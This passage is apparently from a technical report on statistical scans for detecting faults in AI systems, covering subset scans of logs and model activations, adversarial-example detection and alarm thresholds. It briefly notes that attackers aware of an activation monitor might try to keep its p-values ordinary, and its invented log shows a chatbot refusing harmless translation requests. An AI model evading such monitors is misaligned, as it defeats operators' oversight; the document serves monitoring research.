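*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) traces the idea to a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that 12.5 would be expected by chance alone. Tukey used a single cutoff of 0.05, and Donoho and Jin extended the score to a range of cutoffs.

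### Few extreme values or many mild ones

The two scores can disagree about which pattern is stronger. The table compares two sets of 100 p-values, each at the cutoff shown.

| | Probability by chance | Berk-Jones | Higher Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 at or below 0.05 | 1 in 7,400 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| 1 at or below 0.0001 | 1 in 100 | 3.6 | 9.9 |

Higher Criticism gives the single extreme value more than twice the score of the other set, although chance is far more likely to produce the single value. The formula assumes that k, the number of small p-values, follows a bell curve. That is reasonable when chance would produce five small p-values on average, but not when it would produce 0.01, because then a count of one is already 9.9 standard deviations above the average.

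An alarm threshold must therefore be very high to allow for these accidents. In *Higher criticism*, Li and Siegmund (2014) calculated that, for 1,000 p-values, cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the threshold for Higher Criticism from 10 to 31, but the threshold for Berk-Jones only from about 6.1 to 8.6. They also simulated data in which some of the 1,000 underlying measurements had shifted, and recorded how often each score detected the change.

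| Measurements shifted | Size of shift, in standard deviations | False alarm rate | Higher Criticism | Berk-Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 | 1% | 85% | 81% |
| 8% | 1.5 | 1% | 19% | 82% |
| 0.2% | 5 | 0.1% | 67% | 60% |
| 5% | 2 | 0.1% | 11% | 79% |

Berk-Jones does far better than Higher Criticism when dozens of values are mildly unusual, and slightly worse when a handful are extreme. Donoho and Jin suggest a version of Higher Criticism that ignores p-values below 1/N, which removes most of the flukes. But this version also misses rare signals, and it detected the change in the table's top row only 43% of the time.

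Walther (2011), in *The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, found that which of the two scores does better switches when the number of affected values is around the fourth root of the total, which is ten for 10,000 p-values. He also proposed averaging likelihood ratios over the cutoffs instead of taking the maximum. In his simulations, this did about as well as the better of the two scores throughout.

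These comparisons test one fixed set of p-values, with no search over subsets. They still suggest that Berk-Jones is the safer default for an AI operator, because a faulty update would more often make many answers slightly odd than make two or three bizarre. Higher Criticism would suit a search for a few wildly abnormal sessions, but it needs a reference sample large enough to produce very small p-values. With only 99 reference records, no p-value can be below 0.01.

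### Fast Generalized Subset Scan

A log record has several attributes, and a fault may affect only some of them, so McFowland and colleagues' Fast Generalized Subset Scan searches for a set of records and a set of attributes together. One of their examples is a series of pineapple shipments from the same country, all slightly too heavy because smugglers have filled the fruit with drugs. The weight is unusual, but the port and shipping line may be normal.

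The method works as follows:

1. Train a model of normal records on data believed to contain no anomalies. McFowland and colleagues use a Bayesian network, which gives the probability of each attribute's value in light of certain other attributes.
2. Use the model to find the probability of every value in the training data and the new data.
3. Convert each probability in the new data to a p-value by ranking it against the training probabilities for the same attribute. Less probable values get smaller p-values.
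4. Group each new record with others that differ from it in no more than a set number of attributes.
5. Within each group, start with a random set of attributes and find the records that score highest on them. Then find the attributes on which those records score highest, and keep alternating until the score stops rising.
6. Repeat step 5 from other random starts and keep the best result.

Attributes with only a few possible values produce many ties in step 3. Suppose 4% of normal conversations use a chatbot's translation tool, its least-used tool. If each of these conversations got a p-value of 0.04, no normal conversation would have a lower one, and the p-values would no longer be evenly spread. The method instead gives each of them a range from 0 to 0.04. Half of that range is below a cutoff of 0.02, so each conversation counts as half a small p-value. Since these conversations make up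 4% of normal conversations, the total is 2%, as expected.

### A worked search

The following log is invented. Each cell contains a value and, in brackets, the upper end of its p-value range. To keep the arithmetic short, we count a p-value as small only if its upper end is at or below the cutoff.

| Conversation | Language | Tool used | Refusal | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hindi (0.15) | Translation (0.04) | Yes (0.01) | Low (1.00) |
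| 2 | Hindi (0.15) | Translation (0.04) | Yes (0.01) | Low (1.00) |
| 3 | Spanish (0.40) | Translation (0.04) | Yes (0.01) | Low (1.00) |
| 4 | English (1.00) | Code (0.10) | No (1.00) | Low (1.00) |
| 5 | English (1.00) | None (1.00) | Yes (0.11) | High (0.02) |
| 6 | English (1.00) | Search (0.40) | No (1.00) | Low (1.00) |

Four of the conversations ended in a refusal, but their p-values differ because the model has learned that refusals depend on the classifier score. Refusing a high-scoring request is normal for the chatbot, as in conversation 5, but refusing a low-scoring one is rare.

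In this example, we treat all six conversations as one group, use the Berk-Jones score and allow cutoffs up to 0.10. We assume the random start selects "tool used" and "classifier score".

1. On those attributes, the best set of records is conversations 1, 2, 3 and 5. At a cutoff of 0.04, four of their eight p-values are small, which scores 7.5.
2. For those four conversations, the best attributes are tool used and refusal. Six of the eight p-values are now small, and the score rises to 14.9.
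3. On tool used and refusal, the best records are conversations 1, 2 and 3. All six p-values are small, which scores 6 × ln(1/0.04) = 19.3.
4. For those three conversations, tool used and refusal are still the best attributes, so the search stops.

The scan found that the chatbot refuses apparently harmless requests when it uses the translation tool. The scan's result does not include language because the affected conversations are in two fairly common languages.

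### Exact steps and local optima

Each step of the alternation finds the best subset of either records or attributes while the other is held fixed. With the attributes and the cutoff fixed, every record contributes the same number of p-values, so the ranking property from the count scans applies, with records sorted by how many small p-values they have. The same reasoning works for choosing attributes when the records are fixed.

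The scan repeats this for each cutoff, but it needs to try only the upper ends of the p-value ranges and the limit, because McFowland and colleagues prove that the score can't peak between them. In the example, these cutoffs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10.

The whole search can still stop too early, at a local optimum. If it starts with classifier score as the only attribute, conversation 5 is the best record, with a score of 3.9. The classifier score is also the only unusual thing about conversation 5, so the next step changes nothing and the search ends. To reach 19.3, it would have to change the records and the attributes at the same time. As in the multidimensional scan, random restarts make stopping too early less likely.

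McFowland and colleagues used 50 starts. For data with up to 16 attributes, they could check the results by running the exact record search on every possible set of attributes. The version that groups similar records found the true maximum in all 100 datasets for each size they tried. Without the grouping, the score was within 2% of the maximum at least 98% of the time. An operator with about a dozen attributes or fewer can run the exhaustive search instead, but its running time doubles with every attribute added.

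### Rare values and high scores

In this method, a small p-value means that a value is rare, which is a problem for an operator concerned about small groups of users. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations are normally in Kannada. An ordinary log of 1,000 conversations will contain about 20 in Kannada, each with a language p-value of at most 0.02. Together they score 20 × ln 50 = 78 on language alone, although nothing has changed. An operator could avoid this by using language in the model to predict the other attributes but leaving it out of the scan.

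As with counts, an unrestricted search collects values that are extreme by chance, so the score of 7.0 for 15 in 100 is impressive only if the analyst picked those 100 beforehand. In *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs*, Wang, Neill and Chen (2022) estimated what a Berk-Jones scan of connected subsets would find in networks with no real pattern. The best score was about 132 in a random network of 1,000 nodes and 2,677 in a real network of 21,363 nodes. The subsets were also far too large, including almost every node with a small p-value.

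McFowland and colleagues mention that both formulas have a further weakness because they treat p-values as independent, even though p-values from the same record may be related.

### Tests on shipments, hospitals and networks

McFowland and colleagues compared their scan with three methods that use the same kind of Bayesian network:

- A single-record detector ranks records by how improbable each one is.
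- A rule search, Anomaly Pattern Detection, looks for one or two attribute values that many improbable records share.
- A group search, Anomalous Group Detection, builds up a set of records that are similar to each other but unlike normal data.

For the customs test, they used real records of containers shipped from Asia to the United States, with ten attributes such as port, commodity and weight. The records had no labelled smuggling, so they simulated it by copying a random record several times and replacing one or two attributes in each copy with values drawn at random from the rest of the data. Each new value was ordinary on its own but might not fit the rest of the record. They trained the model on 100,000 shipments and made 50 test datasets for each of ten settings.

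The hospital test used emergency visits from Allegheny County, with the previous 90 days as training data and the first two days of a simulated anthrax attack added to the test data. The table shows how well each method ranked the simulated records above the normal ones, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 100.

| Test | Subset scan, Berk-Jones | Subset scan, Higher Criticism | Group search | Rule search | Single records |
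|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 shipments, 1 group of 10, one attribute altered | 76.9 | 52.3 | 62.2 | 47.7 | 18.8 |
| 10,000 shipments, 10 groups of 10, one attribute altered | 54.3 | 41.5 | did not finish | 16.2 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 shipments, 10 groups of 10, two attributes altered | 51.6 | 65.4 | did not finish | 40.2 | 26.7 |
| Hospital visits, simulated anthrax | 63.8 | 49.7 | 74.3 | 51.5 | 47.6 |

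The scan with Berk-Jones did best in nine of the ten customs settings. Higher Criticism did better in the tenth, where the altered records were rarer but each was more unusual, which is consistent with the simulations on single sets of p-values. Checking records one at a time always worked badly when only one attribute had changed.

These tests suited the method because the fake smuggling consisted of near-copies of one record, and the scan grouped records that differed in at most one attribute. Real users affected by the same chatbot fault could differ in language, topic and product at once, so this grouping would separate them.

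The group search was better at identifying the anthrax patients, who had fairly ordinary symptoms but resembled each other. McFowland and colleagues also measured how well each method distinguished datasets with an attack from those without one. The Berk-Jones scan scored 95.4 and the group search 93.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the group search took about a week to analyse one dataset of 10,000 shipments, which would make it too slow for most AI logs. The subset scan's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of records.

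The third test used labelled attacks on a simulated military computer network. McFowland and colleagues kept 22 of the 41 attributes because the attacks were too easy to detect with all of them. When attacks made up 1% of the records, Higher Criticism generally detected them best, since most of the attack records were very unusual on their own. At 10%, the Berk-Jones scan and the group search detected the attacks almost perfectly.

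The scan did poorly on two of the seven attack types at its usual settings. One was a mail bomb, which floods a server with messages. After the researchers simplified the data, every record of the attack was identical and none was especially odd, so there were few small p-values to find. The scan did well once they grouped only identical records and raised the highest cutoff from 0.1 to 0.3, but they acknowledge that an analyst would not normally know to do this. They suggest using labelled examples of the same kind of attack to choose the settings. An AI operator may have labelled examples of familiar abuse, such as thousands of accounts sending the same harmless-looking prompt, but won't have them for a new fault.

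## Scanning the internal activations of a model

A log records a model's inputs and outputs, and both can look ordinary even when the model has a fault. For example, a chatbot might give fluent but wrong answers in one language without any column of the log changing. If the network processes those conversations differently from normal ones, its activations may show the difference. The scan over p-values needs little change to search activations, because each unit in the network takes the place of a column in the log.

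Researchers, many of them at IBM Research Africa, tried this first on images and audio and later on language models.

### One row per input, one column per unit

A neural network consists of layers, each with a fixed number of units. The analyst picks a layer and runs two sets of inputs through the network, a reference set assumed to be normal and the set under test. The analyst then ranks each test activation among the reference activations of the same unit to get an empirical p-value.

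The result is a matrix of p-values with one row per test input and one column per unit. For 800 sentences and a layer of 4,096 units, it has about 3.3 million entries. The search alternates between rows and columns, as in the log example, until it finds a set of inputs and a set of units that together have a large excess of small p-values.

Standard distributions such as the bell curve can fit activations poorly. Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2020) found that activations in some layers were highly skewed or had two peaks (*Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error*).

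The analyst has to choose which kind of p-value to use. A right-tailed p-value is small when an activation is unusually high, a left-tailed one when it is unusually low, and a two-tailed one in either case.

Ties also need care, because many networks contain units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose 70 of 99 reference activations are zero, and so is the test activation. All 99 are at least as high as the test value, so the right-tailed p-value is 1. *Efficient Representation of the Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that counting ties this way biases p-values upwards. One remedy is to draw the p-value at random from the range the tie allows, here about 0.3 to 1.

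### Scanning one input or a group

An analyst can also scan a single input, which has only one p-value per unit. The search then does not need to alternate, because the best subset at any cutoff is all the units with p-values at or below that cutoff. That subset's Berk-Jones score is the number of units in it multiplied by ln(1/cutoff).

Even a normal input gets a large score this way. In a layer of 1,000 units, about 370 p-values will be at or below 0.37 by chance, which gives 370 × ln(1/0.37) = 368. An altered input with 500 such p-values would score 497. The score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of normal inputs.

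Single-input scanning works when something disturbs many units at once, but fails when the disturbance is slight and affects few units. Suppose a fault affects ten of the 1,000 units and raises each one's chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less from 5% to 30%. A normal input has about 50 such p-values, give or take seven, and an affected input has 52 or 53 on average, so nobody could tell the two apart from the count.

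Now suppose the analyst scans 100 affected inputs together. Each of the ten units has about 30 small p-values in its column, compared with the five expected by chance. The highest count among the 990 unaffected columns would typically be about 13, so the ten columns stand out clearly even though none of the 100 rows does.

This advantage shrinks quickly if the group also includes unaffected inputs. If only ten of the 100 inputs are affected, each of the ten affected columns has seven or eight small p-values, and about one in eight unaffected columns has at least eight by chance. The search can still use the fact that the same rows are unusual in the same columns, but the signal is much weaker.

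In *Deep Mining*, Speakman, Cintas and colleagues (2020) altered some of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection, to mislead a 20-layer image classifier. They then scanned groups of images for units with higher activations than expected. The scan detected these images, which they call "weird together", better as the share of altered images in the test set increased.

### Altered images and recordings

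The altered photographs are adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong output. Researchers designed most early activation scans to detect these. Adversarial examples are convenient for testing a detector because researchers can make as many as they like and know exactly which inputs they changed.

Cintas and colleagues (2020) scanned images one at a time in an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. They used 7,000 normal images as a reference set and tested the scan on 1,500 clean and 1,500 altered images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

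In the first two layers, the AUC was between 0.86 and 0.98 for pictures of clothing, depending on the type of attack, and almost 1 for handwritten digits. In the third layer, it was only 0.52 to 0.69 for the clothing pictures, and in some deeper layers it was well below 0.5. The researchers attribute this drop to the autoencoder compressing each image to its basic features and losing the alteration.

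They also compared the scan with Defense-GAN, which reconstructs an image with a generative network and measures how much the reconstruction differs from the original. The table shows the AUC for one type of attack at several strengths.

| Images | Largest change to a pixel, as a share of its range | Defense-GAN | Activation scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 1% | 0.353 | 0.974 |
| Clothing | 25% | 0.969 | 0.999 |
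| Colour photographs | 10% | 0.410 | 0.755 |
| Colour photographs | 30% | 0.503 | 0.997 |

The scan's advantage was largest when the changes were subtle. It also still worked when some of the autoencoder's training data was contaminated. When 9% of the training images were altered, the first layer's AUC for one attack on the clothing pictures fell from 0.964 to 0.823. The reference set was a separate batch of images, so this experiment doesn't show how well the scan works when the reference set is contaminated.

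Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020) applied the same single-input scan to speech recognition in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*. The attacks they studied alter a recording so that the software transcribes it as a phrase of the attacker's choosing, even though the recording can remain 99.9% similar to the original. To test the scan on a system called DeepSpeech, they used 800 clean recordings as the reference set and scanned 200 clean and 90 altered ones.

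The best of the four scanned layers had an AUC of 0.973 on one collection of recordings and 0.982 on another. An existing method, which checks whether the transcript of part of a recording agrees with the transcript of the whole, had scored 0.936 and 0.930. On a second system, Lingvo, the best layer had an AUC of only 0.755, and there was no competing result for comparison.

These layers were identified as the best only after the results were known, and results for the other layers varied widely. One DeepSpeech layer had an AUC of 0.038, so altered recordings almost always scored lower than clean ones. Ranking the recordings in the opposite order would have given an AUC of 0.962. The scan looked only for high activations, and the attack had probably lowered the activations in that layer. An operator who didn't know which layer and direction to examine could have missed the attack or concluded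 that the altered recordings were especially normal.

An attacker who knows about the scan might also try to keep the p-values looking ordinary. Akinwande and colleagues argue that this would be slow, because the attack on Lingvo already took about ten hours per recording on a machine with two graphics processors, but they did not test this claim.

Later studies used group scans for other purposes. *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021) looks for images produced by generative networks, and *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (2022) describes what distinguishes creative outputs from ordinary ones. The scan measures only departure from the reference set, so whether that departure indicates a synthesized image or a creative output depends on the data the researchers chose.

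### False statements in a language model

*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (Rateike, Cintas and colleagues, 2023) is the most relevant study for chatbots. It tests whether language models represent false statements differently from true ones, using sentences such as "Nakuru is a city in Kenya" (true) and "Surrey is a city in Kenya" (false). The paper calls the false sentences hallucinations, although other researchers had compiled them and the models only processed them as input.

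The reference set contained 1,500 true statements. Each test set had 800 statements, 80 of them false. The researchers averaged the results over ten random test sets. They scanned two models: BERT, an older model with 768 units in each layer, and a version of Meta's OPT with 4,096.

False statements pushed some units' activations up and others down, so a scan in one direction would miss part of the pattern. Rateike and colleagues tried two solutions. The first runs separate left-tailed and right-tailed scans and flags every sentence that either one finds. The second runs a two-tailed scan, removes the sentences it finds, and scans the rest again, for a total of three passes. Both used the Higher Criticism score because it tends to select small subsets, and the false statements were a small minority.

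For comparison, they trained a classifier to recognise false statements from the same activations. The table shows the results for two of OPT's layers. Precision is the percentage of flagged statements that were false, and recall is the percentage of false statements that the method flagged.

| OPT layer | Method | Precision | Recall | Sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Union of one-sided scans | 45% | 61% | 13% |
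| 20 | Three two-sided passes | 16% | 73% | 48% |
| 20 | Trained classifier | 33% | 74% | 23% |
| 24 | Union of one-sided scans | 69% | 42% | 8% |
| 24 | Three two-sided passes | 15% | 69% | 47% |
| 24 | Trained classifier | 27% | 75% | 28% |

In layer 20, the union flagged about 107 sentences and found 48 of the 80 false ones. The classifier flagged 180 and found 59, so it caught 11 more false statements but raised roughly twice as many false alarms. On BERT, every method had a precision between 7% and 13%, about the same as flagging sentences at random. Rateike and colleagues take this to mean that BERT hardly encodes whether such statements are true.

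The 69% figure for layer 24 is not robust. Another set of results in the paper's appendix, apparently for the same layer and the same 10% share of false statements, gives the union a precision of only 19%. The standard deviations are large in both sets of results, so the outcome depended heavily on which sentences were in the test set.

The reference set also made the task easier than it would be in practice. Both the reference and the test sentences were short statements about cities, so truth was probably the main systematic difference between them. Real conversations differ from any reference set in many ways, including topic, length and tone. A scan of live traffic might therefore correctly identify an unusual group that is harmless, such as people writing wedding speeches.

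### When anomalies are rare

Rateike and colleagues repeated the test with larger shares of anomalous sentences, and on two other datasets. The first contained sentences from the web, with harmless ones as the reference and toxic ones as the anomalies. In the second, the reference sentences were labelled as unrelated to their context, and the anomalies expressed stereotypes.

The table gives the results for the union of the one-sided scans on OPT. The percentage of normal sentences flagged is calculated from the paper's other figures. The last column is the average number of units that the left-tailed and right-tailed scans had in common.

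| Data | Anomalous share | Precision | Recall | Normal sentences flagged | Shared units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | 10% | 19% | 46% | 27% | 113.2 |
| City statements | 20% | 93% | 29% | 3% | 10.5 |
| City statements | 50% | 100% | 26% | 0% | 0 |
| Toxic sentences | 10% | 15% | 48% | 29% | 650.8 |
| Toxic sentences | 20% | 32% | 42% | 24% | 406.4 |
| Toxic sentences | 50% | 74% | 20% | 7% | 0 |
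| Stereotypes | 10% | 9% | 35% | 38% | 289.3 |
| Stereotypes | 20% | 24% | 46% | 36% | 302.6 |
| Stereotypes | 50% | 88% | 94% | 13% | 0.6 |

Precision rises partly because more of the test sentences are anomalous. Flagging sentences at random would give a precision of 10% when a tenth of them are anomalous and 50% when half are. The share of normal sentences flagged is a fairer measure, and it also improves, falling from 29% to 7% in the toxicity tests. When stereotypes made up 10% of the test set, the scan flagged normal sentences slightly more often than stereotypical ones.

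The number of shared units changes in a similar way. On the city statements, the two scans shared about 113 units when 10% of the statements were false, and none when half were. (The paper's text attributes the 113 to the toxic sentences, but its table lists 651 for those.) The researchers think that the scans identify patterns poorly when anomalies are scarce, and that with more anomalies each scan selects units that shift consistently in its own direction, so the two sets no longer overlap.

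When half the city statements were false, every statement the scan flagged was false, but it found only a quarter of the false ones. Combining the left-tailed and right-tailed scans added almost nothing, apparently because they had found the same statements through different units. Repeating a two-tailed scan worked better. It found 25% of the false statements after one pass and 51% after two, with no false alarms. A third pass raised this to 75%, but precision fell to 78%. The false statements seem to form several groups in the activations, and each pass finds roughly one group.

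The scan's strong result for stereotypes may come from detecting coherence rather than stereotypes. The stereotypical sentences fit their context, whereas the reference sentences were unrelated to theirs.

An anomalous share of 10% is high for localised harm. In the example of 30 flags, the rate was only 1.5% even in the affected segment, so scanning all of that segment's conversations would probably fail. Scanning only the 30 flagged conversations would be more promising, since about 26 of them come from the fault. However, 30 is a small sample, and the reference set would have to consist of ordinary flagged conversations. An activation scan may therefore be more useful for examining an alarm than for raising one.

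### Locating personas

A scan also returns the units in which the pattern appears. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) used this to study 14 personas, which are sets of traits, values or beliefs that a model can adopt in its answers. The personas covered personality traits such as agreeableness, ethical theories such as utilitarianism, and political views such as conservatism. For each persona, they had at least 300 statements that matched it and 300 that did not, all written and labelled by a language model.

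They first compared the layers of Llama 3, Granite and Mistral, which have 32 layers each. They reduced the activations to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and measured how far apart the matching and non-matching statements were. Large differences appeared only in the final third of the layers. For agreeableness in Llama 3, the distance between the two groups' centres grew from 0.4 in an early layer to 27.6 in the last.

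Part of that growth may only reflect larger activations in later layers. The silhouette score compares the gap between groups with the spread inside them and doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations. It rose less, from 0.50 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation. The early layer's score shows that it already separated the two groups to some extent. Still, both measures were higher in the last layer. For this kind of content, that layer is probably a good choice for a monitor that can store activations from only one layer of Llama 3.

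The subset scan covered only Llama 3's last layer. With statements that didn't match a persona as the reference, it found the matching ones with precision of 77% to almost 100% and recall of 76% to almost 100%. Telling a persona from others in the same topic was harder. Precision was 42% for separating agreeableness from the other personality traits, and the scan found only half of the utilitarian statements among the other ethical ones.

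The overlap between personas helps explain this difficulty. All five ethical theories shared 719 of the layer's 4,096 units, and each had 15 to 57 units of its own. The four political views shared 386 units, and each had 84 to 227 of its own. A unit that responds to utilitarianism often responds to other ethical theories, so an unusual activation there would not identify which theory was present. Types of harm may overlap in the same way. If so, a list of anomalous units would be weak evidence about what had gone wrong.

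This method locates categories that researchers already know. The researchers chose the personas, collected labelled statements for each, and then looked for where in the network the differences appeared. To discover an unknown harm, they would have to scan unlabelled conversations and then work out what the flagged ones had in common. The statements were also in English, and the political ones mostly concerned the United States, so the units they found may not be the ones involved in a fault in Kannada.

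### Scans and probes

The main alternative to a group scan is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to recognise one known property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A probe needs labelled examples of the harm, but once trained it can classify each conversation separately, however rare the harm is. A group scan needs no labelled examples, but its result for one conversation depends on the others in the batch.

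The classifier in the 2023 study was a network with several layers of its own, so the comparison doesn't show how the scan would fare against a simpler, linear probe. The comparison was also uneven because the two methods used different data. The classifier had trained on 1,739 false statements and about as many true ones, about inventions, chemical elements, animals and scientific facts. The scan had never been given a labelled false statement, but its reference set contained true statements about cities, the subject of the test. Rateike and colleagues also mention research that questions whether earlier methods for detecting false statements from activations work beyond the data used to develop them.

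A probe is the natural choice for a harm that an operator has already seen many times. A scan makes more sense when there are no labelled examples, provided the operator can first narrow the traffic to a set where the problem is common.

Scans and probes can also work together. In the persona study, a classifier restricted to the units the scan selected performed as well as one using the whole layer. Cintas and colleagues see this as confirmation that the scan found the important units, though other units may carry the same information. The result suggests that an operator could use a scan to identify a smaller set of activations to store, then use a probe to monitor them for the same problem.

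### What live use would require

The scan itself need not take much computing power, since Rateike and colleagues ran all their experiments on a laptop, but storing the activations could be a major obstacle. Suppose an operator handles 1,000,000 conversations a week and keeps one layer of 4,096 units, at two bytes per activation. Saving the activations for only the last token of each conversation (a token is a word or part of a word) takes about 8 gigabytes a week. Saving all 32 layers for that token takes 262 gigabytes, and saving them for every token takes 262 terabytes if conversations average 1,000 tokens. Cintas and colleagues kept only the last token because it summarises the whole sentence, but a harmful passage in the middle of a long conversation might have little effect on that token's activations.

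The operator also needs a separate reference set of activations for each version of the model. Retraining changes the activations, so comparing a new version with the old version's reference set could make every conversation look anomalous. The operator can run the same reference conversations through the new version with little compute. But if the update has damaged the model's handling of Kannada, the activations from the Kannada reference conversations will reflect that damage, and the scan will treat it as normal. Somebody has to check the new version's responses to the reference conversations before the operator uses its activations as the reference set.

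A single reference set is also unlikely to suit all users, because ordinary conversations in a rare language can look anomalous, as they can in the log scan. Separate sets for each language and product would avoid this, but small groups may not have enough verified conversations to fill one. Rateike and colleagues assume that the reference set contains no anomalies and leave small amounts of contamination to future work.

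Outside monitors cannot record a closed model's activations themselves. A regulator or university investigating a commercial chatbot would need the company to run the scan or provide access to the activations.

The experiments on audio, autoencoders, false statements and personas all used prepared datasets, and none of the papers reports a trial on a deployed product. The experiments show that a scan can find some kinds of anomaly when the reference set closely matches the test data. They did not measure how often a scan would raise a false alarm on a normal week's traffic, or test whether it would detect a new harm before users complained.

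## Setting the alarm threshold after a search

A scan always returns a highest-scoring subset, even in a week when nothing is wrong, so the operator has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. The operator cannot interpret the highest score as if it came from an ordinary test.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 records with independent p-values and no unusual pattern. About 50 of the p-values fall below 0.05 by chance. An unrestricted search with that cutoff selects exactly those 50, because each one raises the Berk-Jones score and any other record would lower it. The score is 50 × ln 20, or about 150. If someone had picked those records in advance, that score would mean the data were about 10⁶⁵ times as probable under a real pattern as under the null hypothesis. But an unrestricted search of a log this size typically produces a score of about 150 even when there is no unusual pattern.

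The number of small p-values varies from week to week, with a standard deviation of about 7. To keep the false alarm rate below 5%, the operator would have to set the alarm threshold at 63 small p-values, a score of about 189. If a fault caused five of the ten records in Kannada to have small p-values, the count would rise by only about five, and the scan would probably miss the fault.

Suppose instead that the records come from 100 languages, with ten in each, and the search may select only one whole language. At least one language will have five or more small p-values by chance in only 0.6% of weeks. Five small p-values out of ten are therefore strong evidence after this search, even though they score only 8.3, far below the 150 that was no evidence after the unrestricted search.

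### Repeating the search on data with no pattern

The binomial distribution gives the thresholds for those two searches. For most others there is no such formula. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* explains that, except in the simplest cases, nobody knows the exact distribution of the highest score. Kulldorff's original scan therefore relied on simulation, which Neill (2009), in *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, calls randomisation testing:

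1. Scan the real data and record the highest score.
2. Create a copy of the data in which the null hypothesis is true.
3. Run the whole search on the copy, with the same time windows, restrictions and number of random starts. Record the highest score, whichever subset it comes from.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Rank the real maximum among the simulated ones. The p-value is (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of copies).

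If 12 of the 999 copies score at least as high as the real data, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. The reasoning is the same as for a single record's empirical p-value, with whole datasets in place of records.

An analyst can easily get step 3 wrong by comparing the winning subset's score with that same subset's scores in the copies. In the first example, the 50 winning records would have only two or three small p-values in a typical copy, so the result would look overwhelming every week.

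A week can also contain more than one real pattern. Wang and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which is to remove the first significant subset, scan again, and compare the new maximum with the original threshold. This is conservative, so it may miss weaker patterns.

### Simulated, shuffled and past data

The p-value is only as good as the copies. An operator can get data with no pattern in three main ways.

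| Method | What it assumes | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson simulation: draw each segment's count at random around its baseline | Baselines are correct, and counts are independent and follow the Poisson distribution | Overdispersion |
| Permutation: shuffle the real records | Records are exchangeable if nothing is wrong | Use of one language growing faster than the rest |
| Quiet periods: scan past weeks | Past weeks contain no real harm and resemble future weeks | A new model or classifier |

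Poisson simulation is simple, but can give a threshold that is much too low. In the earlier example of 500 segments with a baseline of four flags each, an alarm at 14 flags in any one segment had a false alarm rate of about 4% a week. If the counts instead follow a negative binomial distribution with a variance twice the mean, that rate is 96%, and the threshold has to be 22 flags to bring it back to 4%.

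Neill compared 12 versions of the scan on four sets of health data from Allegheny County, covering emergency visits and sales of cough medicine, fever medicine and thermometers. Randomisation testing did not improve detection and could lead to many false alarms. Inaccurate baselines are one likely reason. For example, a 28-day average lags behind a fast seasonal rise, so real counts exceed their baselines in many places at once. Simulated counts drawn from those low baselines do not show this widespread excess, so the seasonal rise can set off a false alarm. Neill recommends abandoning randomisation testing when there is enough history to set the threshold from past scores.

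Suppose each flag has a language and a week. The permutation method shuffles the weeks among the flags, which keeps the total for each language and each week but breaks any link between language and week. It is attractive to outside researchers because it needs no exposure data. But it cannot detect a fault that raises flags equally in every language, because the shuffled data contain the same rise.

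Shuffling also works only if the search is restricted. An unrestricted search picks the same 50 small p-values wherever the shuffle puts them, so every shuffled copy scores as high as the real data and the permutation p-value is always 1. In *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies*, Arias-Castro, Castro and colleagues (2015) therefore studied the structured problem of finding an unusual stretch in a sequence of independent observations. They proved that, with enough data, a permutation test is as powerful as a test whose threshold is set using the true null distribution.

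They also tested replacing each value with its rank before scanning. For data that follow a bell curve, a pattern then has to be only 2.3% stronger to be detectable, provided it isn't too short. The analyst can calculate the threshold for ranks once for each dataset size, whereas permuting the original values requires hundreds of new searches every time. Ranks also reduce the influence of extreme values. This matters for data with a very long tail, such as some response times, because sums of the shuffled values can have a long tail too. *Calibrating the scan statistic* (2020) warns that this can cause problems for methods that set a separate threshold for each subset size and assume the shorter tail of a bell curve.

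The repeated search has to include every step that uses the data. *Scan Statistics for Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes with Extreme-Value Calibration* (2026) illustrates this by comparing a control sample with a sample of cases, which for a chatbot could be classifier scores from before and after an update. The method converts each later score to the proportion of earlier scores at or below it, then looks for a narrow range that contains too many of the converted values. To get a p-value, it pools the two samples, randomly relabels the scores as "before" and "after", and repeats both the conversion and the scan. If the operator reused the original conversion, the relabelled data would not reflect the error from having a limited number of earlier scores. Even with both steps repeated, the permutation test fails when entries are linked, for example because one user wrote several of them.

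The third method sets the threshold from real past data instead of artificial copies. In his later outbreak tests, Neill scanned each day of the original hospital data, before adding any simulated outbreaks, and recorded that day's highest score. With two years of data and one false alarm allowed per month, the threshold is roughly the 24th-highest of these scores. Those two years might have included real outbreaks, so he repeated the tests on simulated Poisson counts with the same local and seasonal trends, and the results were very similar.

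Past scores already reflect overdispersion, holidays and imperfect baselines, but they give a poor estimate of how often very high scores occur. An operator that has 52 weekly scores and wants one false alarm a year might set the threshold at the highest score. The true false alarm rate could then easily be anywhere from three a year to one in 20 years, even if the service stays the same. Most AI services change, and scores from before a major update may no longer apply.

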